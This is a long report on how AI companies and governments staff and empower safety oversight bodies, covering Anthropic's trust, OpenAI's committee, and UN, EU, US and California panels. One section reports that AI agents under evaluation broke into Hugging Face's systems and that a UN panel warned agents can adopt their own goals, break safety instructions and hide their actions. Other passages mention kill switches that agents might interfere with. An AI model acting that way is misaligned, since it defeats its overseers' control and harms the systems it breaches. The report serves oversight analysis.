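Christiano has clearer contributory expertise in alignment than any other outside member of these bodies. He might be inclined to trust methods he helped to invent, but he has also spent years studying how they could fail. He is keeping his job as a senior adviser at the government's AI testing centre, but will now recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Few people have his knowledge, and his appointment at OpenAI means the government can use less of it.

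### How Anthropic's trust elects directors

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 and called it an experiment the company was not yet ready to recommend to others. The trust has five seats for people with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

Anthropic's trust holds a special class of shares that pay nothing but let it elect and remove certain directors, eventually a majority. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before it sold shares to the public, describes the arrangement that took effect with the sale. The trust elects four of the seven directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors.

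Anthropic's trust works mostly through the directors it chooses. The company did not expect it to intervene in everyday decisions or ordinary commercial strategy, but thought it could ensure that executives had reason to check models for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to release them first. Sharma (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement on whether a risk assessment and the resulting release plan are adequate.

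One important exception is that the board and the trust must both approve the risk report when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's model adds little to the danger other companies' models already pose. A second opinion is sensible here, since a company can make that argument for as long as it has a reckless competitor.

### The trustees and their directors in October 2026

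Kahn (2026) names the four trustees in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. The fifth seat was vacant.

| Trustee | Position | Main knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Chief executive, Clinton Health Access Initiative | Global health |
| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive, Center for a New American Security | Foreign policy and national security |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the Federal Reserve and Nobel laureate | Economics and financial crises |
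| Christopher Stubbs | Professor of astrophysics, Harvard | Physics and large scientific projects |

Anthropic's board had six members and one vacancy, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report on the filing. Anthropic did not announce who had appointed one of the members, Chris Liddell. In *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the company's charter, loops infers by elimination that the trust appointed him.

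| Director | Chosen by | Main knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive | Shareholders | Machine learning |
| Daniela Amodei, president and chair | Shareholders | Management and AI policy |
| Yasmin Razavi, Spark Capital | Shareholders | Investment |
| Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix | Trust | Software and business |
| Chris Liddell, former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors | Trust (inferred) | Finance and government |
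| Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of Novartis | Trust | Medicine and drug approval |

All seven of the trustees and trust-chosen directors are eminent, and several have expertise that Anthropic can use. Bernanke won his Nobel Prize for research on banks in financial crises, which is relevant because AI may cause serious economic disruption. Anthropic credits Narasimhan with overseeing the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, so he has often had to decide whether the evidence was strong enough to justify releasing a risky product. Fontaine knows about the foreign governments that might steal or misuse a model.

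Stubbs is harder to classify. He helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, was the first project scientist for a major observatory, and belongs to JASON, a group that advises the US government on defence science. He also uses AI daily in his research. His record is a strong example of what Collins and Evans call referred expertise, and Shah cited his leadership of large scientific projects when Anthropic appointed him. But using a model does not teach anyone how it might deceive its testers, and the astronomers in Collins's test had trouble even with a neighbouring branch of physics.

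None of the seven has a background in alignment or machine-learning research. The director who knows most about the technology, Dario Amodei, also makes the release decisions.

The trust began with more relevant expertise. Its first members included Christiano and Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, who had worked on AI and national security. Both left by the spring of 2024, Christiano for the government's AI Safety Institute and Matheny because of a possible conflict of interest. Their departures were probably good for the trust's independence, but the trustees replaced the two men with people from other fields. Most alignment specialists have worked for an AI company or a government testing body, or depend on money from one, so a strict conflict-of-interest rule leaves rather few candidates.

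The trust has since had a more awkward departure. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, joined in January 2026, and Anthropic quoted Shah praising his background in law and international affairs. In August he left to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. A trustee who might later work for the company has a reason not to annoy it, even without owning shares, though there is no sign that Cuéllar went easy on Anthropic in the hope of a job. A waiting period between the two roles would remove most of that concern.

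The one-year terms have a similar weakness. A trustee who quarrels with the other trustees needs their votes to return the following year, although executives cannot dismiss a trustee for an unwelcome vote. Longer terms would make dissent safer but make it harder to replace a trustee who had stopped paying attention.

### Ways around the trust

Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes three ways to change the trust's powers, one of which allows a large enough majority of shareholders to act without the trustees' consent. Anthropic defended this as a safeguard in case the experiment failed, and planned for the required majority to rise as the trust gained power. This rule protects the trust fairly well while shareholders disagree with one another, but not if nearly all of them want it gone.

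The 2026 arrangements added another check. According to 凤凰网, it applies to one of the trust's four board seats. If the trust fills that seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and put the question to a vote of employees. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. Without that seat, the trust has three directors, the same number as the founders elect.

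Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. An employee vote might still protect safety, since some staff joined Anthropic because of its mission. But OpenAI's staff had a large financial interest in siding with their chief executive in 2023, and many of Anthropic's employees own shares.

The trust has also weakened its own position by leaving a board seat empty. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors had become a majority of the board. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, pointed out that one of them, the software executive Jay Kreps, stepped down in May. His seat was still vacant in late October, so for five months the trust's appointees were at most half of the board. According to loops, the charter then in force let the chief executive break most ties. The trustees could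 have restored the majority by filling the seat. It was strange to leave it open just before one of the largest share sales in history, though they may have been searching carefully.

Outsiders would struggle to enforce the trust's terms. Sharma notes that ordinary investors can sue over the trust agreement only if they have held at least 10 percent of the relevant votes for a year and keep that share throughout the case. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected in October, such a stake would cost on the order of $100 billion. The trustees, the company and the founders have separate rights to enforce the agreement, but the public has none.

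The founders' advantage may not be permanent. If they can no longer form a majority among themselves, their special shares will vote in proportion to everyone else's. According to KSL, the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms once most of the founders have left and those shares no longer exist. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic in practice once enough founders leave. The choice of trustees may therefore matter more in ten years than it does now.

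### Knowledge, time and reliance on staff

Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Before Stubbs joined, Kingston similarly argued that the trustees covered foreign policy and economic disruption reasonably well but were weaker on loss of control, the danger that AI systems will stop responding to human direction. Kingston acknowledges that Bernanke endorsed a book warning of that danger, which suggests that he takes the problem seriously, but not that he could find a fault in a plan to prevent it.

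Suppose a safety team reports that a new model behaved well in every test. An alignment specialist would ask whether the model could tell it was being tested, and whether anyone had trained it on similar tests. A director unfamiliar with either problem might reasonably accept the result. Collins's question about the gravitational-wave prototype was similar.

The members also have little time to learn. Shah and Fontaine run large organizations, and Stubbs is a professor. KSL reported in October that the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board had two members, Narasimhan and Liddell. Narasimhan was also running Novartis, one of the world's largest drug companies.

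Defenders of such boards can reply that no director could personally check a frontier model. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team studies how each model could help cyberattackers before it is released. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and outside evaluators also test models. On this view, a director mainly needs to recognize a weak answer and have the standing to insist on a better one, and Bernanke and Narasimhan both have ample experience of doing so.

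This is a good argument against filling every seat with machine-learning researchers. But it holds only if the staff and evaluators can tell the directors what they have found, including things the chief executive would prefer to leave out. A company's directors usually hear from people who work for the chief executive, whereas the Cambridge residents heard from scientists on both sides, most of whom did not share a boss.

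OpenAI's 2023 board did not always get the information it needed. Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), describes a meeting in late 2022 at which Altman said a joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three new features of GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the joint board had approved only one. On another occasion, after a long board meeting, an employee told a director that Microsoft had tested the model in India without the joint board's approval.

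Toner, a policy researcher, found the discrepancy by asking to see a document. Sutskever was the board's best scientist, but he worked for Altman. These examples suggest that a director can discover a missing approval without technical expertise. They give less reason to think that such a director would catch faults that leave no paperwork, such as a badly designed test.

The 2025 conditions should have improved matters, since Kolter receives whatever the company's directors regularly receive. But if executives leave something out of the board papers, it will be missing from his copy too.

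A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 involved both of the channels that directors are supposed to rely on, internal safety staff and outside evaluators. The Associated Press reported that month that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what the company called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. He said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

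Outsiders cannot easily judge who was right. A company that holds dangerous technical secrets needs rules about who can share them, and safety researchers can break those rules like anyone else. But the three also warned in a letter that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, any other employees who reached the same conclusion may now tell evaluators less, and the evaluators may then have less to tell the directors.

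The safety committee is well placed to deal with the problem. Its members could interview researchers without managers present, hire their own evaluator, or ask to approve any dismissal of someone who deals with outside testers. Christiano would know what to ask these people, which is a better reason to appoint him than the hope that he could test the models himself.

Anthropic's trustees similarly depend on management. They receive advance notice of certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and they vote on some risk reports, but management writes those reports. Sharma asks who ensures that the company gets the required approvals before it acts. Mowshowitz believes Anthropic is willing to embed outside evaluators in the company. These evaluators would be more useful to the trustees if the trustees chose them and saw their unedited findings.

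A board without specialists has to rely more on its staff and is less able to notice when they have left something out. Adding one alignment specialist to each body would help, because an experienced researcher knows which results ought to exist and can ask why they are missing from the report. It would not solve the problem of omissions if nobody told the specialist anything.

### Releases and policies that changed

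There is no public case of OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's trust stopping a release. The committee's members reviewed o1 before it came out, but no published account attributes any changes to them. In November 2025 the Associated Press asked Kolter whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one. He declined to answer because its proceedings were confidential.

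The committee may have delayed models or demanded safeguards without telling anyone, and executives may have fixed problems before it could object. Meta's Oversight Board publishes its decisions, so outsiders can at least count how often it overrules the company. Aprill complained that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed" when, like OpenAI, it has to disclose so little.

A few policy changes are public. OpenAI's first safety committee, which included Altman, recommended independent oversight of safety, and OpenAI responded by setting up the committee under Kolter. This is some evidence that a committee that includes the chief executive can still give advice that limits his role, but it is weaker evidence of independence, because Altman presumably agreed to the change.

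The attorneys general had a larger effect on OpenAI's structure than its own directors did. OpenAI had planned to end the non-profit's control of the company but dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the two offices. Neither attorney general is an AI specialist. Their influence came from their power to sue OpenAI, and they used that power to protect a committee that included people who understood the technology.

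Anthropic's trust has changed the membership of the company's board, which is the trust's main job. It also contributed a closing commentary of about two pages to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company intends to publish every year. No public evidence links the trust to a change in a particular model or safety policy. Kevin Frazier, the law professor who interviewed Yoshino about Meta's board, called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" (quoted in Stokel-Walker). That gamble is difficult to assess because the trustees have not openly opposed the company on anything that would cost it money.

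### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other large American developers have not given outsiders comparable power over their models. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to create an ethics board, but it never published the members' names. Google DeepMind has since relied on internal councils, including one led by co-founder Shane Legg on the safety of very capable AI. That council's members have plenty of expertise, but they are employees.

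Meta published a framework in February 2025 that left decisions about risky models to senior executives. The Oversight Board has no authority over whether Meta releases a model. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholder votes, so Meta's directors could not easily overrule him either.

A committee of Microsoft's board of directors oversees the company's policies on responsible AI, along with environmental and social matters. Microsoft's joint safety board with OpenAI dealt more directly with the technology and reviewed GPT-4 before release. But Microsoft employees went ahead with a test in India without waiting for the joint board's approval.

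Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation under Nevada law, which lets directors consider the public good as well as profit. CNBC reported in 2025 that the company had given up that status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission.

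## Government and international AI panels, 2023–2026

A company can limit outside scrutiny by declining to set up a board or by restricting the board's powers, but governments can create panels without the company's consent. Most of the panels they have created for AI only give advice, and none can stop a company from releasing a model. The founding texts of three of these panels differ considerably on who may be a member.

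| | US Homeland Security board (2024) | UN scientific panel (2025) | EU scientific panel (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats | Up to 35 | 40 | Up to 60 |
| Who appoints | Homeland security secretary | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | European Commission, after an open call |
| Members act as | Representatives | Individuals | Individuals |
| Term | 2 years, renewable twice | 3 years | 2 years, renewable |
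| Employees of AI companies | Allowed | Allowed, with at most two members from one employer | Barred |
| Declarations of interest | None mentioned | Required | Required and published |
| Grounds for removal | None needed | None stated | Breaking the rules on independence or confidentiality |
| Power to demand information | None | None | Can ask the Commission to demand it |
| Power to stop a model | None | None | None, but can alert the Commission |

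### The Homeland Security board

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security to set up a board on the use of AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and pipelines. The department's founding notice, *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024), made every member a representative of an organization or interest group, which exempted them all from the government's checks for conflicts of interest. The department promised a balanced membership in the notice, but the secretary exempted the board from the Federal Advisory Committee Act because of its sensitive subject, so critics would have had little legal basis for challenging the choice of members.

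The members of the US Department of Homeland Security's Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board included the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sundar Pichai of Google's parent company Alphabet, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia (Morris, 2024). Shepardson (2024), in *US Homeland Security names AI safety, security advisory board*, called it a "blue-ribbon board". It had more than 20 members, and the department's announcement, reprinted in SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024), also mentions infrastructure executives, civil rights leaders, academics and policymakers.

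Calling these executives representatives was at least honest, since nobody would expect Altman to set aside his role at OpenAI. They also suited the board's job fairly well. The board advised the operators of power grids and transport systems, and a chief executive can promise that a company will change a product or share information about a threat. They would have been a poor choice to judge whether their own companies' models were safe, because they had a large stake in the answer and many of their employees knew more about how a model might fail.

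In November 2024 the department published a framework, developed with the board, that suggested voluntary responsibilities for AI developers and infrastructure operators. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and that week the department ended the memberships of its advisory committees, including the board, which had lasted about nine months. The board's members served at the secretary's pleasure, so the department could remove them as easily as the health secretary later removed the vaccine committee. Their prestige did not protect the board, perhaps because executives with their own access to the White House had little reason to defend it.

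### How the UN chose 40 experts

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI outside the military. The UN General Assembly created it in August 2025 through the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which required the Secretary-General to hold an open call and recommend 40 people. He had to weigh expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary outlook, and geographical and gender balance, and consider governments' nominations. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff could not serve.

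More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the UN's artificial intelligence panel in about five weeks, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Guterres says in *Statement by the Secretary-General* that the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the candidates. The General Assembly then voted on all 40 candidates together. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records 117 votes in favour, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The members' terms run until 11 February 2029.

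The American delegate complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel, the Inquirer reported. The complaint has some merit, since the published criteria do not explain why the UN chose these 40 applicants over about 2,560 others. But the United States also thought that AI governance was outside the UN's remit, so a more open procedure would probably not have changed its vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, saying he helped to manage a state-owned bank. Because there was a single vote on the whole list, Ukraine could not reject him without rejecting everyone else.

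The United Nations' *Panel Members* gives short biographies of its AI panel's members, who come from 37 countries and are mostly university computer scientists. In March 2026 they elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, for work on the machine-learning methods behind current AI. Ressa is a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Her experience is relevant to AI and disinformation, which the panel also covers, but her prize would be only a prestige credential in a discussion of whether an AI agent could escape its developers' control.

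Only two of the panel's 40 biographies mention AI safety or alignment. Qinghua Lu works on AI safety at Australia's national science agency, and Maximilian Nickel leads alignment research at Meta, a company the panel may have to assess. The biographies are only a few lines long and leave things out (Bengio's does not describe his safety research), so the members surely know more about the subject than this count suggests.

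The limit of two members per country restricts recruitment from the United States and China, whose companies build nearly all the most capable models. Each has two seats, the same as Germany. The two Americans specialise in AI for scientific discovery and in computational linguistics. The limit also makes room for people who know how AI performs in African languages or in health programmes in poor countries, and a panel mostly from California would be weaker on both. The limit is a sensible choice for a report on all the effects of AI, but a less obvious one for work on frontier models.

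### Independence from governments and companies

Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the bargaining behind the resolution in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Those countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone wanted to protect the panel from large technology companies, yet four of the 40 members work mainly for such companies in the United States. Judging by the members' biographies, the companies appear to be Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Salesforce.

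Governments approve the UN climate panel's summaries for policymakers line by line. This makes them more likely to accept the summaries, but it is slow and lets them weaken the scientific findings. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a milder arrangement for AI, in which a separate advisory council could review the experts' annual report and add footnotes. The General Assembly did not create a council. The UN says that the AI panel's findings need no UN approval and that the secretariat does not direct its scientific work.

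The panel is not fully separate from the UN's own offices. According to Oweke, governments did not want to put the secretariat in the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and asked for support from across the UN. That office still coordinates the secretariat, and it helped review the candidates. The Assembly also has some influence because it can reconsider the panel's terms of reference in a review due in 2027, two years before the members' terms end.

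In July 2026 the panel published a preliminary report. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, said that the panel's report did not establish its independence. The panel's report named its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but gave no amounts or conditions. The panel had also not published its members' declarations of interest. Dignum was not hostile to the panel, having served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it.

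Tucker and colleagues also pointed out that the report warned that developers often assess the safety of their own models, but then relied heavily on developers' evidence. They added that it gave more space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to the harms of existing systems, which matched the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. The reliance on developers is hard to avoid for a panel that can only review existing research and cannot demand documents. The panel may well have chosen the right emphasis, but it could easily have explained how it made that choice.

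### The dispute of September 2026

That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 21 September the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first short single-topic report, on this incident. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarizes the findings. The immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic security. The panel was more worried that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. It said that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents.

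Four days later, Ahmed reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Byline Times, 2026) that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. At least one of the panel's named funders comes from the Omidyar Network, which has invested in such a company. The network disclosed in April 2024 that it had bought nearly 50,000 shares in Anthropic, according to *The Guardian's Funding Relationship With Liberal Group Omidyar*, an article from the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet hostile to the donor.

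A conflict of interest is not evidence that anyone changed a finding. An investor in Anthropic might welcome criticism of OpenAI, but the panel's main concern was training methods in general, which does not help Anthropic. The members also publicly criticized a leading developer in their first year, which would be unusual for a captured panel. The dispute raised more doubt about the panel's disclosure rules than about its findings. Members must disclose their interests, but the resolution does not require the UN to publish the disclosures and does not specify when a member must stand aside.

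Kahl reports in *One Expert, Many Seats* (2026) that the UN assessed candidates' declarations of interest before nominating anyone and, where necessary, agreed on safeguards such as recusal from particular discussions. Kahl considers this good practice. Tucker and colleagues would like the panel to publish full declarations, as the European Medicines Agency does, and to have a standing committee on conflicts of interest. These views are compatible, because a private check can be thorough even if outsiders cannot verify it.

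### The EU's tests of expertise and independence

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models in the EU's AI Act of 2024. The Act also provides for a scientific panel to advise the office, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* sets the rules for choosing the panel's members.

Candidates must have "up-to-date" scientific, technical or social expertise that bears on AI, its effects or the enforcement of the Act. A specialist in discrimination law could qualify, as could a machine-learning researcher. Requiring current knowledge gives the Commission a reason to turn down someone famous for work done long ago. The regulation does not mention prizes or seniority.

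The Commission must also try to appoint between one and three people from each of the 30 EU and European Economic Area countries. If every country has a qualified applicant, the one-person minimum accounts for half of the 60 seats. The Commission can depart from this rule to avoid gaps in expertise. At least 48 members must be nationals of those countries, so at most 12 can come from elsewhere, including the United States and China, which dominate frontier AI.

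The independence test is stricter than the UN's. Throughout their term, members may not work for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also declare any other interest, their own or a close relative's, that someone might reasonably see as a problem. The Commission publishes these declarations with the members' CVs. Under these rules, the UN panel's members from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Salesforce would have had to leave their jobs to serve.

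The test has some gaps. The ban starts with the member's term, so it does not exclude someone who left OpenAI the month before. It covers the member's own contracts but does not mention a company's gifts to the member's university. Before the Commission wrote the rules, the Irish civil liberties group ICCL sent it a letter, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), arguing that AI companies had invested heavily in universities to influence regulators indirectly and that the panel should avoid any conflict of interest. That standard would probably exclude a large share of the best machine-learning departments. Publishing the declarations is a reasonable compromise if people read them.

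The European Commission (2025) sought 60 experts for the AI Act's scientific panel. Applications were open from June to September 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission announced the members on 1 June 2026. Its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) describes members with experience of frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and the effects of AI on society.

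### Alerts and requests for information

The European Commission lists warning about systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models, among the panel's main responsibilities. Members can prepare a formal warning, called a "qualified alert", on their own initiative, but it needs the support of a simple majority (31 of the 60). The panel has no vote on the outcome. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to act or close it. Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model and, in serious cases, have the provider restrict or withdraw it.

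Getting information takes fewer votes but more steps:

1. A member with responsibility for a particular task, called a rapporteur, gets the support of at least a third of the panel, or 20 members.
2. The rapporteur shows that the task would be impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary.
3. The AI Office weighs the request against the company's trade secrets, normally within two weeks. If it refuses, it has to give reasons.
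4. If the office agrees, the Commission can demand the information from the company.
5. Only the rapporteur and the contributors to the task, usually two, can see it.

A minority of the panel can therefore ask for evidence the majority considers unnecessary. This is a good rule for a mixed panel, because a few specialists may see a problem before the rest do. But the rapporteur must justify requesting documents without knowing what the company has, and a badly designed safety test may look fine from outside. If the panel then wants to issue an alert, 57 members may have to vote on evidence they have not been allowed to read.

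The Commission also has considerable control over the panel. It appoints the members, chooses which of them do each task, and names the chair on the panel's recommendation. It can dismiss a member for breaking the rules on independence or confidentiality, but the regulation does not list an unwelcome opinion as a reason. The Act forbids members to take instructions from anyone. They have more protection than most American science advisers, although the Commission can decline to reappoint them after only two years.

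The Commission can hire individual panel members to evaluate models on its behalf, so they could run tests themselves instead of reading about them. Few advisory bodies have this kind of access to direct evidence. The panel is six months old, and it is too early to say how often the Commission will hire members for this work or whether it will act on their alerts.

### California's four advisers

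California took a quicker approach. On 23 September 2026 its governor, Gavin Newsom, named four people to advise on proposals under his recent executive order on AI. Newsroom America's *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026), which is based on the governor's announcement, gives their backgrounds:

| Adviser | Background |
|---|---|
| Jason Goldman | Led product work at Google and Twitter in their early years; the White House's first chief digital officer |
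| Gillian Hadfield | Professor at Johns Hopkins who works on AI alignment |
| Alondra Nelson | Professor at the Institute for Advanced Study and former acting head of the White House science office |
| Rob Reich | Stanford professor and former senior adviser to the US AI Safety Institute |

They are to help with three recommendations. California might require frontier companies to accept independent verifiers, who would work inside each company and assess its safety tests themselves. It might require an emergency shutoff, or "kill switch", for frontier models. It would also widen the definition of a critical safety incident to cover a loss of control like the one at Hugging Face.

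The advisers suit the first and third of these tasks well. All four know how governments or large organizations work, and these tasks largely raise questions about institutions, such as how to pay a verifier, whom the verifier reports to and what counts as an incident. But a kill switch requires someone who knows where copies of a model might be running and whether a capable agent could interfere with the switch. Hadfield works in a field close to this, but she came to it from law and economics, and none of the four has made a career of building large models or securing the computers they run on. The order calls for national experts, so the state could still bring in engineers.

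The advisers cannot demand information from a company or stop a release. The governor chose them himself, and the announcement does not mention a fixed term or a disclosure rule. This matters less for a few people drafting proposals than for a standing panel, because their proposals take effect only if the state adopts them, and companies and critics can attack them in public first. If California does require verifiers inside the companies, these advisers may affect access to information more than any of the larger panels.

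### One scientist in several seats

Bengio co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU's. He also chairs the group that advises Canada's AI safety institute. After the AI summit of November 2023, Britain commissioned him to chair the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science of AI safety, according to the UK government's page on the report. The most detailed questions have been about his roles in Britain, and Kahl sets out both the questions and the government's answers.

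In April 2025 the government announced that it would give a £720,000 contract, without competition, to Mila, the AI institute that Bengio founded in Quebec. The contract paid for researchers and writers to work on the report. The government justified the award by citing Mila's "unique relationship" with Bengio, the report's chair. There was a practical case for choosing Mila, because the writers needed to answer to Bengio and Mila could employ them. Officials prepared the conflict-of-interest assessment that the law required. When asked in the House of Lords to publish it or a summary, a minister replied that the law required only confirmation that the assessment existed.

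The second case is the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the UK AI Security Institute. The government named Bengio to its expert advisory board in July 2025. By February 2026 the fund had £27 million and was supporting 60 projects, including one that Bengio leads at LawZero, a non-profit he founded. The government itself publicly announced the project and Bengio's connection with LawZero.

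In October 2026 a member of the Lords asked what part the advisory board had played in funding decisions, what interests its members had declared, whether any had recused themselves, and how much LawZero had received. The government answered that LawZero would get up to £697,756 over 21 months, and that the board "has no role in individual grant selection or funding decisions". The money goes to the organization for staff and running costs, not to Bengio personally. The government did not address the questions about declared interests and recusals.

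The separation between advising and choosing grants is a proper safeguard, and there is no evidence that Bengio influenced the award. Kahl stresses that the questions are for the institutions, not allegations against Bengio. But advisers on the programme's direction could still favour their own kind of research without seeing any applications. The government announced the board on the day it opened the first call for proposals, so it is unclear whether the members helped to shape the call. A one-line statement of who recused themselves, and when, would have addressed most of the concern.

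A fund for alignment research needs advisers who understand alignment, and most people who do are running projects that need money. If Britain had barred the fund's advisers from applying for grants, it would have lost either Bengio's advice or LawZero's project. Li's study of grant panels found that reviewers both favour their own fields and judge them better, so excluding them also removes expertise. The US government has had a similar problem since OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, because its testing centre can no longer use him on model evaluations.

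Kahl mainly complains that each institution checks only its own decision. A procurement official looks at the contract and a grant panel looks at the application, but nobody has to consider how the two relate. Kahl thinks each body should ask about a candidate's other roles where they affect the job, but does not want a world authority on expert appointments, which would be absurd. Asking about other roles seems right and would take very little effort.

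Overlapping membership also makes the panels less independent of one another. If the UN panel, the EU panel and the International AI Safety Report agree about a risk, their agreement is weaker evidence if some of the same people helped to write all three, though a minister may take it as three separate confirmations. One appointment can also help a person get another. When Britain chose Bengio to chair its report, it listed his place on a UN advisory board among his credentials. He was plainly qualified without it, but a less distinguished expert could collect several seats because each body trusted the previous one's choice.

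### Employed testers

Members of these panels have other jobs. Oweke notes that the UN's 40 experts meet mostly online. The EU's experts work on particular tasks when the AI Office asks them to. Panel members can read a company's safety report and notice what is missing, but they will seldom have time to repeat the tests.

The UK AI Security Institute, which began in 2023 and took its present name in 2025, hires researchers and engineers to evaluate AI models. According to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level*, a summary of a meeting of digital ministers, staff test models before and after release, attack them to find weaknesses (red-teaming), and publish Inspect, free software that others can use to run evaluations. In 2024 the institute and its American counterpart tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the company released it.

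Employing staff also makes it easier to choose people for what they know. A government filling 40 or 60 public seats has to consider nationality, balance and how the list will look, while a laboratory can hire a 27-year-old who is very good at breaking safeguards but unknown to ministers. At Theranos, a junior laboratory worker noticed problems that a board of former cabinet secretaries had missed, and current hands-on skill is probably at least as important in testing AI.

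However, the institute depends on companies for access. It has no legal power to demand a model before release or to stop the release if the results are bad. A company that disliked its findings could share less next time, which gives the institute some reason to stay on good terms. Its staff work for a government department, so ministers can change its priorities or budget, and some of its best researchers will have worked for AI companies or hope to. Industry also contributed to the Alignment Project's £27 million. Employing experts full-time therefore does much more to secure expertise than independence, though this doesn't mean that the institute is lenient with anyone.

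### Outside auditors from 2028

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it as the first state law in the United States to require this. Developers covered by the law will have to give auditors access, which the British institute gets only by invitation.

Annual audits are poorly suited to prevention, because a company may release several models between audits and auditors normally report after the fact. Their findings can still have consequences if regulators, insurers or customers act on them. The verifiers that California is considering would be inside the company all year and could see a safety test before the release it was meant to inform. However, they would also get to know the staff and might become reluctant to embarrass them.

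Much will depend on who picks the auditor. If developers choose and pay their own, as companies generally do with financial auditors, a firm that finds too many faults may lose the client. Commercial biosafety committees have the same problem. A state agency could reduce it by assigning auditors or by limiting how many years one firm can audit the same developer. Auditors also need a standard to audit against. If they only check whether a company has followed its own safety framework, they could approve a company whose framework is weak.

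The auditors will have to recruit from the same small field as everybody else. Someone who recently left OpenAI's safety team would know where to look in OpenAI's records, but might own its shares and would be reviewing friends' work. If a rule barred such people from auditing their former employer for two or three years, they could still audit Anthropic or Google, where they would know the techniques and have less to lose by finding a fault.
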